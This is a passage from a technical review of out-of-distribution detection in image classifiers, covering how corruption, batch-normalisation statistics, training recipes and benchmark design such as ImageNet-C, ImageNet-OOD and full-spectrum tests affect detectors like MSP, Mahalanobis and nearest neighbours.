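| Ordinary softmax | 10.2% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, fitted on clean validation data so that confidence matches accuracy. This constant is also a stored reference. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption became more severe. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some entries in a set of online advertising records with random ones, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

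Dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ensembles were the most robust to corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method's calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe.

Good calibration doesn't make confidence a good detector of new classes. A calibrated classifier should be less confident about a fox obscured by fog, and the lower maximum softmax probability (MSP) would then cause the detector to wrongly flag a known class as new.

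### Natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether models that do well on synthetic corruptions, such as the algorithmically generated fog in ImageNet-C, also do well on unmodified photographs collected in new ways. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including newly collected test sets, video frames and 38 corruptions.

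They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, predicting shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and measured how far a model lies above it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr)$$

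"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) defines effective robustness as accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. Models with high effective robustness to corruption often had little or none on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and the correlation between the two was 0.24. Training on larger and more varied data was the only remedy that helped across several natural shifts, and its effect was small. In the best case it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

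A detector that works on images with artificial noise may therefore still fail when a hospital changes its scanner. This is an inference from Taori and colleagues' tests of classifiers, which use the same features as detectors.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison and found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data across architectures, training set sizes and training times. The pattern held for satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, but was weaker for the WILDS tissue images and for some corruptions of CIFAR-10. They also offered a theory based on Gaussian data, in which changes to the data's covariance affect the correlation's strength.

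*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this pattern can reverse when models memorise noisy training data that also contains irrelevant features. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can then do worse on shifted data. So although accuracy on clean images is usually a useful guide to accuracy after a shift, an engineer still has to measure accuracy on the new data.

### Stored averages inside the classifier

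Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch-normalisation layers. Each layer of such a network produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers covering the image. Batch normalisation keeps these numbers in a steady range by subtracting the channel's mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ over all images in the current batch and all positions in the grid. It also keeps a running average of both, which is frozen after training and used for every new image. The classifier therefore stores a mean and a variance for each channel, much as a Mahalanobis detector stores means and a covariance for the final features.

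If fog shifts the values in a channel, the mean stored from training no longer matches their average, and the next layer receives values outside the range it was trained on. In 2020 two groups tried recomputing the mean and variance from the images being classified, which requires no labels or retraining.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) cut ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 by recomputing its batch-normalization statistics on the corrupted images. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 networks they took from a standard software library improved, often by about ten points of mCE. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) reached an mCE of 60.3 with a ResNet-50, and the recomputed statistics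 also improved calibration.

The weights of these networks never changed, so much of the information needed to recognise the objects must have survived the corruption, and the old averages had kept the networks from using it. The same kind of failure reversed the order of fox and badger in the earlier example, but here it occurs inside the classifier.

Batch normalisation is only part of the cause. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with two alternatives that store no averages. These networks had mCEs of about 72, better than with frozen batch normalisation but worse than with the updated version. The researchers suggest that corruption shifts the internal values of these networks too, but that there is no explicit mean and variance to correct.

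The stored training statistics are still useful as a reference for measuring change. Schneider and colleagues computed the distance between these statistics and those of corrupted images, averaged over the network's layers. This distance correlated with the error rate, especially among corruptions of the same type. An operator could use it to estimate how much a new condition has raised the classifier's error rate without labeling any of the new images.

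### What updated averages leave uncorrected

A detector uses features computed after all these layers, so new averages should bring the features of foggy images closer to the stored ones. On CIFAR-10, Nado and colleagues found that updating the averages brought the spread of the final features in their main directions closer to that of the training data, but did not make it match. The remaining mismatch could still cause false alarms in a Mahalanobis detector.

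When Nado and colleagues updated the statistics in only the last batch-normalisation layer, performance was worse than with no update, because mismatches from earlier layers had already built up. Recentring a detector's stored mean may not be enough for the same reason if the layers before it remain uncorrected.

### When batch averages backfire

Averages from a few images are unreliable. Without any help from the training averages, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images with the same corruption to beat the frozen network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. For smaller batches they blended the two. If $\mu_s$ is the stored mean and $\mu_t$ is the mean of $n$ current images, the blended mean is

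$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The number $N$ sets how much weight the training data keeps. With $N=16$, a single image gets a weight of only 1/17, yet this was enough to lower ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. One image can help because every channel contains many positions to average over.

The images also need to share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, the error rate was 60.9% with updated averages and 61.1% without updating. Nado and colleagues, however, mixed 19 corruptions and still found better calibration with updated averages than with frozen ones. When conditions last, as they do for a camera in fog, the averages don't need to be updated for every batch. Averages taken from the first batch and kept for all later ones worked almost as well as fresh averages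 for each batch.

The update can reduce accuracy when the inputs have not changed systematically. On ImageNetV2, it lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%, although calibration error improved from 8.5% to 6.5%. The stored averages still described these photographs well, and the update replaced them with rougher estimates.

Even large batches can cause errors if their classes are unbalanced. Nado and colleagues assume that test images are independent draws from one distribution, but most images from a camera beside a fox den will show foxes. Suppose foxes and deer are equally common in training, and on some channel foxes average 4 and deer average −4, both with variance 1. The stored mean is 0 and the stored variance 17. Fog then adds 5 to every value.

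| Averages used | Typical fox | Typical deer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, clear weather | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Stored, fog | 2.18 | 0.24 |
| From a balanced foggy batch | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| From a foggy batch of foxes only | 0.00 | – |

With the stored averages, the foggy deer falls on the fox side of zero. Using the averages of a balanced batch instead returns both animals to their clear-weather positions. In the batch of foxes, subtracting the batch mean removes the difference that sets them apart from deer, so about half of them fall on the deer side. A batch of only badgers would also be centred on zero, which could hide the evidence a detector needs to flag them as novel.

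### Pretraining on web images

The benefit of new averages disappeared for networks pretrained on very large image collections. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, the update lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. With pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same network scored 51.7 before the update and 51.6 after it, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found a similar loss of benefit in a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that many of the pretraining images resembled the corrupted ones, so the stored averages already reflected such images.

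In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. This undermines ImageNet-C as a test of unfamiliar conditions for models trained on such images. The researchers also used the means and covariances of image features to measure the distance between collections. ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark, LAION-C, was at about 70.

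LAION-C applies six highly artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches, or stickers. Across 58 models, accuracy had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but was lower and varied widely on LAION-C. A large vision transformer pretrained on LAION correctly classified 99.8% of clean images, 88.2% of images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images with stickers.

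The objects were still recognisable in principle. After further training on the same distortions, the transformer reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models far outperformed the best person on three distortions and did about as well as that person on the other three. One of those other three breaks the picture into bent vertical lines, and people did better than the models on its strongest version.

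Pretraining without labels has also improved robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the backbones it compares. Only a linear classifier was trained on top of the backbone, using ordinary ImageNet images, so the robustness must come largely from the pretrained features. *Align & Invert* (2025) tested the previous model, DINOv2, on 100 ImageNet images and found that its features stayed similar to those of the original images under heavy blur and reduced resolution.

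But *Align & Invert* measured average similarity over image patches, and a high average can hide a shift in the narrow directions that matter most to a Mahalanobis detector. Most vision transformers also normalise each image separately and store no batch averages, so the 2020 remedy can't be applied to them. If corruption does shift their features, the detector itself has to handle the shift.

### Whether a better classifier makes a better detector

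Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained, which makes them a good test of whether a more accurate classifier also gives a better detector, as engineers often assume. For each network, the researchers averaged AUROC over 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images.

More accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these networks had been trained on images altered to fool them, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The most accurate network, trained with a recent recipe called TorchVision 2, reached 80.9% accuracy, but its average AUROC was 74.3%, compared with 89.1% for the original recipe. Another recipe reached 79.9% accuracy with an AUROC of 86.7%, so high accuracy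 alone does not make detection poor.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the damage to techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both. These techniques compress the features into a smaller region and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and novel images overlap more.

Training for robustness to corruption had a much milder effect. AugMix trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and DeepAugment trains on images that another network has distorted. The table combines the mCEs that Schneider and colleagues report for models without updated averages and the accuracy and AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues report for the same training recipes.

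| Training recipe | mCE | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 76.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 75.9% | 88.6% |

The last recipe removed almost a third of the corruption error and left detection performance roughly unchanged. But the known images in these detector tests were clean, so the AUROC column doesn't show whether the detectors would mistake a corrupted image of a known class for an unknown class.

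The choice of detector mattered mainly in combination with the recipe. The pairing of the two explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone. ReAct and other methods that depend on particular activation levels did best on the original recipe and worse on many others. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers with those of the training data, was more stable. For heavily customised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors of this kind, along with nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance. Detectors that use training statistics can therefore be the safer choice on clean images.

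One of their measurements does bear on corruption. They computed AUROC separately for known images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For MSP the figures were 90.7% and 67.7%, for nearest neighbours 89.1% and 84.0%, and for GRAM 89.7% for both. If a share $p$ of the known images is classified correctly, the overall figure is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=p\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

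If corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy $p$ from 76.2% to 39.2%, as it did for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and changed nothing else, the extra mistakes would lower MSP from 85.2% to 76.7% and nearest neighbours from 87.9% to 86.0%. GRAM would not change. Real corruption also shifts the features, which affects nearest neighbours and GRAM directly.

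## ImageNet-OOD and altered images of known objects

Corruption shifts an image's features and also causes classification mistakes, and detectors perform far worse when the two act together. Yang and colleagues measured this with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes whose photographs look much like ImageNet's. MSP's AUROC was 79.8% when the known images were clean ImageNet pictures, but 55.5% when they were corrupted pictures from ImageNet-C. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell to 39.7%, which means it usually ranked a corrupted picture of a known object as more unfamiliar than a clean picture of a new one.

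The 2023 study tested 13 convolutional networks, all trained only on ImageNet. Researchers have since tested newer detectors and larger backbones, and they disagree about what an alarm should be for.

### Choosing the new classes

Many earlier sets of novel images each came from one narrow domain, such as textures or plants, so a detector could do well on them by responding to a picture's general look. The Princeton group took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection of about 21,000 classes that includes ImageNet. The two collections were gathered the same way, so their pictures should look alike.

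But many of the other classes overlap with ImageNet's. The class names come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Yang and colleagues first removed every ImageNet class and everything above or below it in the tree. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream, which is an ImageNet class. They then removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not connect the two.

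A network may also learn broader classes than its labels suggest. One trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat would then be an unfamiliar-looking example of a known class. To avoid such cases, the researchers widened each ImageNet class to the broadest category that still separated it from the others, and treated that whole category as known.

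Finally, they spent 20 hours picking 637 classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures. They dropped the aqualung, for example, because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class. This left 31,807 images. None of the classes is an animal or a plant, so the collection does not test whether a detector can spot a new animal among known ones, which is the case that matters most for a wildlife camera.

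### Corrupted pictures as the known images

The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks, always with ImageNet-OOD as the novel data. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of known objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of them. MaxCosine compares only the direction of the features with that of each class's weights. ASH-B sets most of an input's features to zero and the rest to a single value. It calculates its cut-off from the input's own features, so it stores no training statistics.

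| Detector | Clean known images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| MaxLogit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| MaxCosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
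| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

On ImageNet-C, the four detectors that scored below 50% are the only four that store training statistics. But as in OpenOOD v1.5, those statistics explain only part of the drop, since MSP, which stores none, also lost 24 points. ViM differs from energy only in its residual. The two scored the same on clean images, but ViM scored five points lower on corrupted ones, so the residual accounts for only about five of the 33 points that ViM lost.

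Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours lost 21 and 20 points, fewer than MSP. They ranked near the bottom mainly because they were already poor on clean images, as the plain Mahalanobis score often is on convolutional networks. These results therefore don't show how either detector would perform on corrupted images with a backbone that suits it.

The novel images stayed clean, unlike those in the 2026 test by Lee and colleagues, so any detector that responds to image quality was bound to score lower.

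### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues tested whether the poor results on artistic images arose only because paintings are further from ImageNet than the new classes are. They measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet picture, using a network trained without labels on a different collection. They then sorted the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images by distance into 100 groups each and measured how well the detectors separated each group from clean ImageNet pictures. At the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct separated artistic versions of known objects from clean pictures better than they separated new objects. The control depends on the network used to measure distance, since another network might have placed the images differently.

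A photograph of an ostrich shows the effect without any change of style. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%. MSP, which uses that confidence as its score, still ranked the ostrich as more familiar than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

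A ViM threshold strict enough to catch two-thirds of the novel images would also flag the zoomed ostrich, while an MSP threshold could catch 95% of them without flagging the ostrich. One image is weak evidence about the average case, but it shows that a detector's score can change greatly while the classifier's output barely changes.

The researchers also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector should have no basis for ranking one image as more familiar than another, and its AUROC should be about 50%. The detectors scored about that on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged severely blurred pictures as unfamiliar and ranked severely noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. They also tended to rank ImageNet-R pictures as familiar.

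Some of the response to blur and noise must therefore come from the way the network's layers process any picture, even before training. Training may strengthen, weaken or reverse this bias, so we cannot use the experiment to predict which corruptions a detector built on a trained network will flag. The experiment still gives a reason to test blur and noise separately, because averaging their results could hide opposite errors.

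### Full-spectrum results from 2023 to 2026

The known images in OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test are less altered overall because many are clean. Zhang and colleagues drew the 10,000 corrupted images evenly from all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, break the results down by novel dataset and compare their own detector with those on OpenOOD's public leaderboard. Their figures for older detectors therefore add detail to the same experiment but don't independently replicate it. The table shows AUROC on a ResNet-50. The averages cover five novel datasets, and the clean averages combine Zhang and colleagues' results for harder and easier datasets. SSB-hard, the hardest of the five, contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K.

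| Detector | Clean known images, average | Full-spectrum, average | Full-spectrum, SSB-hard | Full-spectrum, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 67.7% | 56.7% | 69.3% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.7% | 58.6% | 39.2% | 86.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.6% | 68.8% | 56.6% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.5% | 66.3% | 43.8% | 90.3% |
| ViM | 84.4% | 69.1% | 45.9% | 93.1% |
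| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% | 55.3% | 81.1% |
| ASH | 88.7% | 76.3% | 54.7% | 89.5% |

Performance differed sharply between datasets, which the averages don't show. On SSB-hard, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM did worse than guessing. On textures they beat MSP by 17 to 24 points, even though many of the known images had been altered. A close-up of a texture probably lies much further from the stored features than a corrupted known object does, while a new object can lie closer. An operator who expects only inputs very unlike the training data could reasonably choose one of these detectors, but it would be useless for finding new species.

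The ranking also depends on the network. On a 200-class version of the benchmark with a smaller network, the full-spectrum averages were 61.4% for MSP, 61.9% for Mahalanobis, 62.8% for nearest neighbours and 64.4% for ViM. ReAct did well on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 but was among the worst in the Princeton study, as one would expect of a detector so sensitive to the training recipe.

ASH, which stores no training-set statistics, had the best average on ImageNet. However, its calculation relies on features never being negative, and in many modern networks they can be. On clean ImageNet images, one version of ASH had an AUROC of 89.7% with the ResNet-50 but only 22.7% with a vision transformer.

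Guglielmo and Masana designed ranked activation shift (RAS) to work on both kinds of network. From the training images they compute $\mu_j$, the average size of the $j$-th largest feature. For a new input, they find the position $\pi(j)$ of its $j$-th largest feature and replace the value there with the stored one:

$$\bar z_{\pi(j)}=\mu_j$$

They then compute the energy as usual. On the same transformer, RAS had an AUROC of 81.5%.

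The RAS score depends only on the order of the features, so doubling all of them would not change it. On the ResNet-50, the full-spectrum test lowered RAS from 86.6% to 70.3%, a larger fall than MSP's. A change in the overall size of the features cannot have caused that fall, so the altered images must have changed which features were largest.

Changing how the network learns has helped more in some cases. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with AugMix, MSP's full-spectrum AUROC on the harder novel images rose from 60.8% to 63.1%. The AUROC of SHE, which compares an input with a stored pattern for each class, rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in their study. This is likely because the features of a network trained on altered pictures shift less when conditions change, so the stored patterns still fit. On easier novel images, AugMix did not improve SHE.

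Of the detectors tested, MOS dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both classes and groups to classify and detect. MOS requires a specially trained network, and it scored lower than MSP on clean images.

### Evidence that new content matters more

Unlike some other studies, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most detectors respond more to an image's content than to its appearance. They compare defining a novel image to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains can be removed from a heap of sand before it is no longer a heap. For a classifier trained on the label "African elephant", "African bush elephant" is a new label but hardly a new object. They therefore measure how far an image has shifted instead of deciding whether it is novel.

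Their measurement uses CLIP, a network that gives images and captions comparable features. They used captions that varied either the object or the style to learn a rotation of these features that puts object information in one half and style information in the other. The separation is good but imperfect. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly using only the object half, 70.1% using the full features, and 7.3% using only the style half.

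Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, according to their distance from ImageNet pictures in each half. They treated each group as novel and measured how well eight detectors on a ResNet-50 separated it from ImageNet's test images. If $x_i$ is the AUROC at level $i$, the sensitivity is the slope of a straight line through the results, in points of AUROC per level:

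$$\text{sensitivity}=\left|\frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)(i-\bar i)}{\sum_{i}(i-\bar i)^2}\right|$$

They repeated the test on generated pictures in 51 styles, because ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style.

| Detector | Photographs, semantic | Photographs, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | 1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.64 | 2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
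| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 1.73 | 3.52 | 0.75 |

On photographs, most detectors scored almost 40 AUROC points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. Nearest neighbours, one of the weakest detectors in the Princeton study, was the most sensitive to content. A larger covariate shift usually made images slightly harder to detect, probably because it also made the object harder to recognise.

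The direction often changed with the generated pictures, and detectors such as Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours flagged images more readily as the style became more extreme. Mahalanobis was slightly more sensitive to style than to content. It responded to style about 13 times as strongly as MSP did, and nearest neighbours responded about seven times as strongly. In this respect, the study's results match the Princeton results.

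The two studies also measure different things. Long and colleagues treat every group of pictures as something to flag, so they never test whether a detector accepts a known object in fog. Their results are good evidence that detectors respond to content among ordinary photographs, but they do not show that a detector will ignore bad weather.

### New classes, any change or likely errors

Suppose wildlife cameras take 1,000 pictures in fog. The classifier labels 800 pictures of known species correctly and 150 incorrectly, and the other 50 show species it wasn't trained on. A detector of new classes should flag those 50. A detector of classification errors should flag 200, because the classifier also gets the 50 pictures of new species wrong. A detector of any change in conditions should flag all 1,000.

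Yang and colleagues cite four studies that favour judging a detector by how well it finds the classifier's errors. They include Jaeger and colleagues' *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023) and Guérin and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). This approach avoids arguments about which elephants count as new, and it matches a common reason for running a detector, which is to stop the system from acting on wrong labels. According to Yang and colleagues, all four studies found that no recent detector was better than MSP at finding errors.

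The Princeton experiments gave the same result. The table uses the same ImageNet-C and ImageNet-OOD images as before, and only the definition of a correct alarm changes.

| Detector | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7% | 51.9% |

One set of scores can produce such different results if, for example, two badgers have unfamiliarity scores of 5 and 7, two correctly labelled foxes have 2 and 3, and two mislabelled foxes have 8 and 9. A badger outscores a fox in four of the eight pairs, so the AUROC for detecting new classes is 50%. For detecting errors, badgers and mislabelled foxes should outscore correctly labelled foxes. They do so in all eight pairs, so the AUROC is 100%.

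More generally, the AUROC for errors is a weighted average of two quantities:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{error}}=w\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{mistake}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of novel images among those the detector should flag. $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$ is the chance that a novel image scores higher than a correctly classified known one, and $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{mistake}}$ is the chance that a misclassified known image does.

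This helps explain a result on clean images. MaxLogit was 0.7 points better than MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding errors, even though every new object also counts as an error. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new objects almost identically. MaxLogit's advantage came from ranking misclassified ImageNet pictures as more familiar than MSP did. That reduces false alarms when only new classes count, but it also makes the detector miss the classifier's mistakes.

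Error detection also has drawbacks. The formula shows that if most errors involve known objects, a detector can score well while detecting few new ones. MSP scores 80.8% on corrupted images but only 55.5% on new classes, so a biologist using it to look for new species would receive many mislabelled images of known ones. Yang and colleagues also point out that systems that learn new categories over time need to identify which images show them. An error detector's target also changes whenever someone retrains the classifier.

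Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) argue in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that new classes and changed conditions should be detected separately. Their example is a car whose vision system was trained to recognise other cars by day. The system needs one alarm for a bicycle, which it was not trained to recognise, and another for nightfall, when the objects are familiar but it is likely to make more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues would instead accept a familiar object in any conditions. The two views are compatible if the second alarm warns about the conditions without rejecting each image.

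To combine detection with accuracy, Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, which gives credit for passing an image that the classifier gets right or flagging one that it gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{OAA}=\frac{\text{passed and right}+\text{flagged and wrong}}{\text{all images}}$$

In the foggy example, a detector that flagged exactly the 50 new animals would score 85%, because it would miss the 150 mislabelled pictures. A detector that flagged every foggy picture would score 20%, and a perfect error detector would score 100%.

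On an ordinary ResNet-50, the scores averaged over all thresholds were 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for MaxLogit and 0.655 for energy. These differences are tiny, but the order reverses for detecting altered images. Energy separated ImageNet-C from clean ImageNet with an AUROC of 68.1%, compared with 64.6% for MSP, and ImageNet-R with 87.0%, compared with 80.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours here, so their results do not show which detector would best detect changed conditions.

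### Whether a classifier's features can reveal new classes

Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog experiments showed how a classifier can miss obvious differences, make a more radical objection. Detectors that read features measure whether those features are unusual, and detectors that read logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Neither type tests whether the image comes from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix this.

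They support the argument by dividing the Mahalanobis detector's errors into parts. First they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features of both known and novel images. A real detector would never have the novel images to train on. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, because even a rule trained on the right answers could not separate those images. They then let the Mahalanobis detector use only the principal directions that worked best for a given novel dataset. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and on vision transformers it closed almost all of the gap to the oracle.

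An engineer cannot choose these directions in advance. On one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and plants. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to suppress unhelpful directions using training data alone, but on the transformers neither did much better than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis formula with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As they did so, the model described ImageNet's features less well but became steadily better at detecting novel images. This suggests that a more accurate description of the training data does not always make a better detector. Their network was a ResNet-50. On some transformers, directions in which the features vary little carry useful evidence, so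 equal weights will not always help.

Detectors that use logits can mistake ordinary pictures for novel ones, both when dog breeds look alike and when a picture shows several objects. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could take more than one label, and logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The detectors can also mistake novel pictures for ordinary ones. The classifier labeled pictures of striped textures so confidently that the detectors did no better than chance on them.

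Teaching a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images can reduce its accuracy on altered ones. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which adds unrelated pictures to the training set and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those pictures. On a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of most novel datasets, but accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than 10 points. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure also lost its advantage on ImageNet, where it is much harder to collect extra pictures that resemble the novel images the network will encounter later.

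Li and colleagues think designers should first decide whether a system ought to cope with a change or report it. Designers usually try to keep a classifier's output the same when an image becomes noisy or comes from another hospital. The better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the change from that output.

Some evidence supports a less pessimistic view. The oracle was linear, so a more flexible rule might separate images that it could not, and calling its remaining error "irreducible" may be too strong. That error also shrinks as networks grow. With the largest DINOv2 network it was a little over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, so most of the information needed to recognise the new classes was in the features. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a smaller DINOv2 network, with only its final classifier trained on ImageNet, beat an ordinary network of the same size in every detection test,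 including the full-spectrum ones.

The existing detectors still fell well short of the oracle on the largest network. In the 2026 full-spectrum comparison on the ResNet-50, no detector exceeded 61.3% on SSB-hard.

An engineer who can predict what kinds of new objects are likely to appear could add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice.

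## The 2026 test that corrupted known and novel images alike

Corruption such as fog can affect novel images as well as known ones, but the ImageNet-OOD and full-spectrum tests altered only the known images. In 2026 Lee and colleagues corrupted both, using ImageNet as the known data. The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM detectors then performed worse than chance, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) lost 14 points of AUROC but stayed well above chance.

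Using training statistics is only part of the cause. On other backbones, several detectors that use them did better than MSP, and dividing each feature vector by its length repaired much of the damage to the Mahalanobis score.

### Corrupting only the novel images

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), Song, Sehwag and colleagues tried the reverse of a full-spectrum test, leaving the known images clean and applying 22 types of corruption to the novel ones. The known images came from CIFAR-10, and the threshold let 95% of them pass. They expected corruption to make novel images easier to catch, because the training data contained hardly any corrupted images.

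The table shows how many novel images the Mahalanobis detector missed before corruption, and how blur and geometric distortions changed that figure.

| Novel images | Missed when clean | Effect of blur and geometric distortions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 7.3% | About five times as many missed |
| VOC12 photographs | 10.8% | About five times as many missed |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 8.9% | Modest decrease |
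| Photographs from the internet | 76.5% | Modest decrease |

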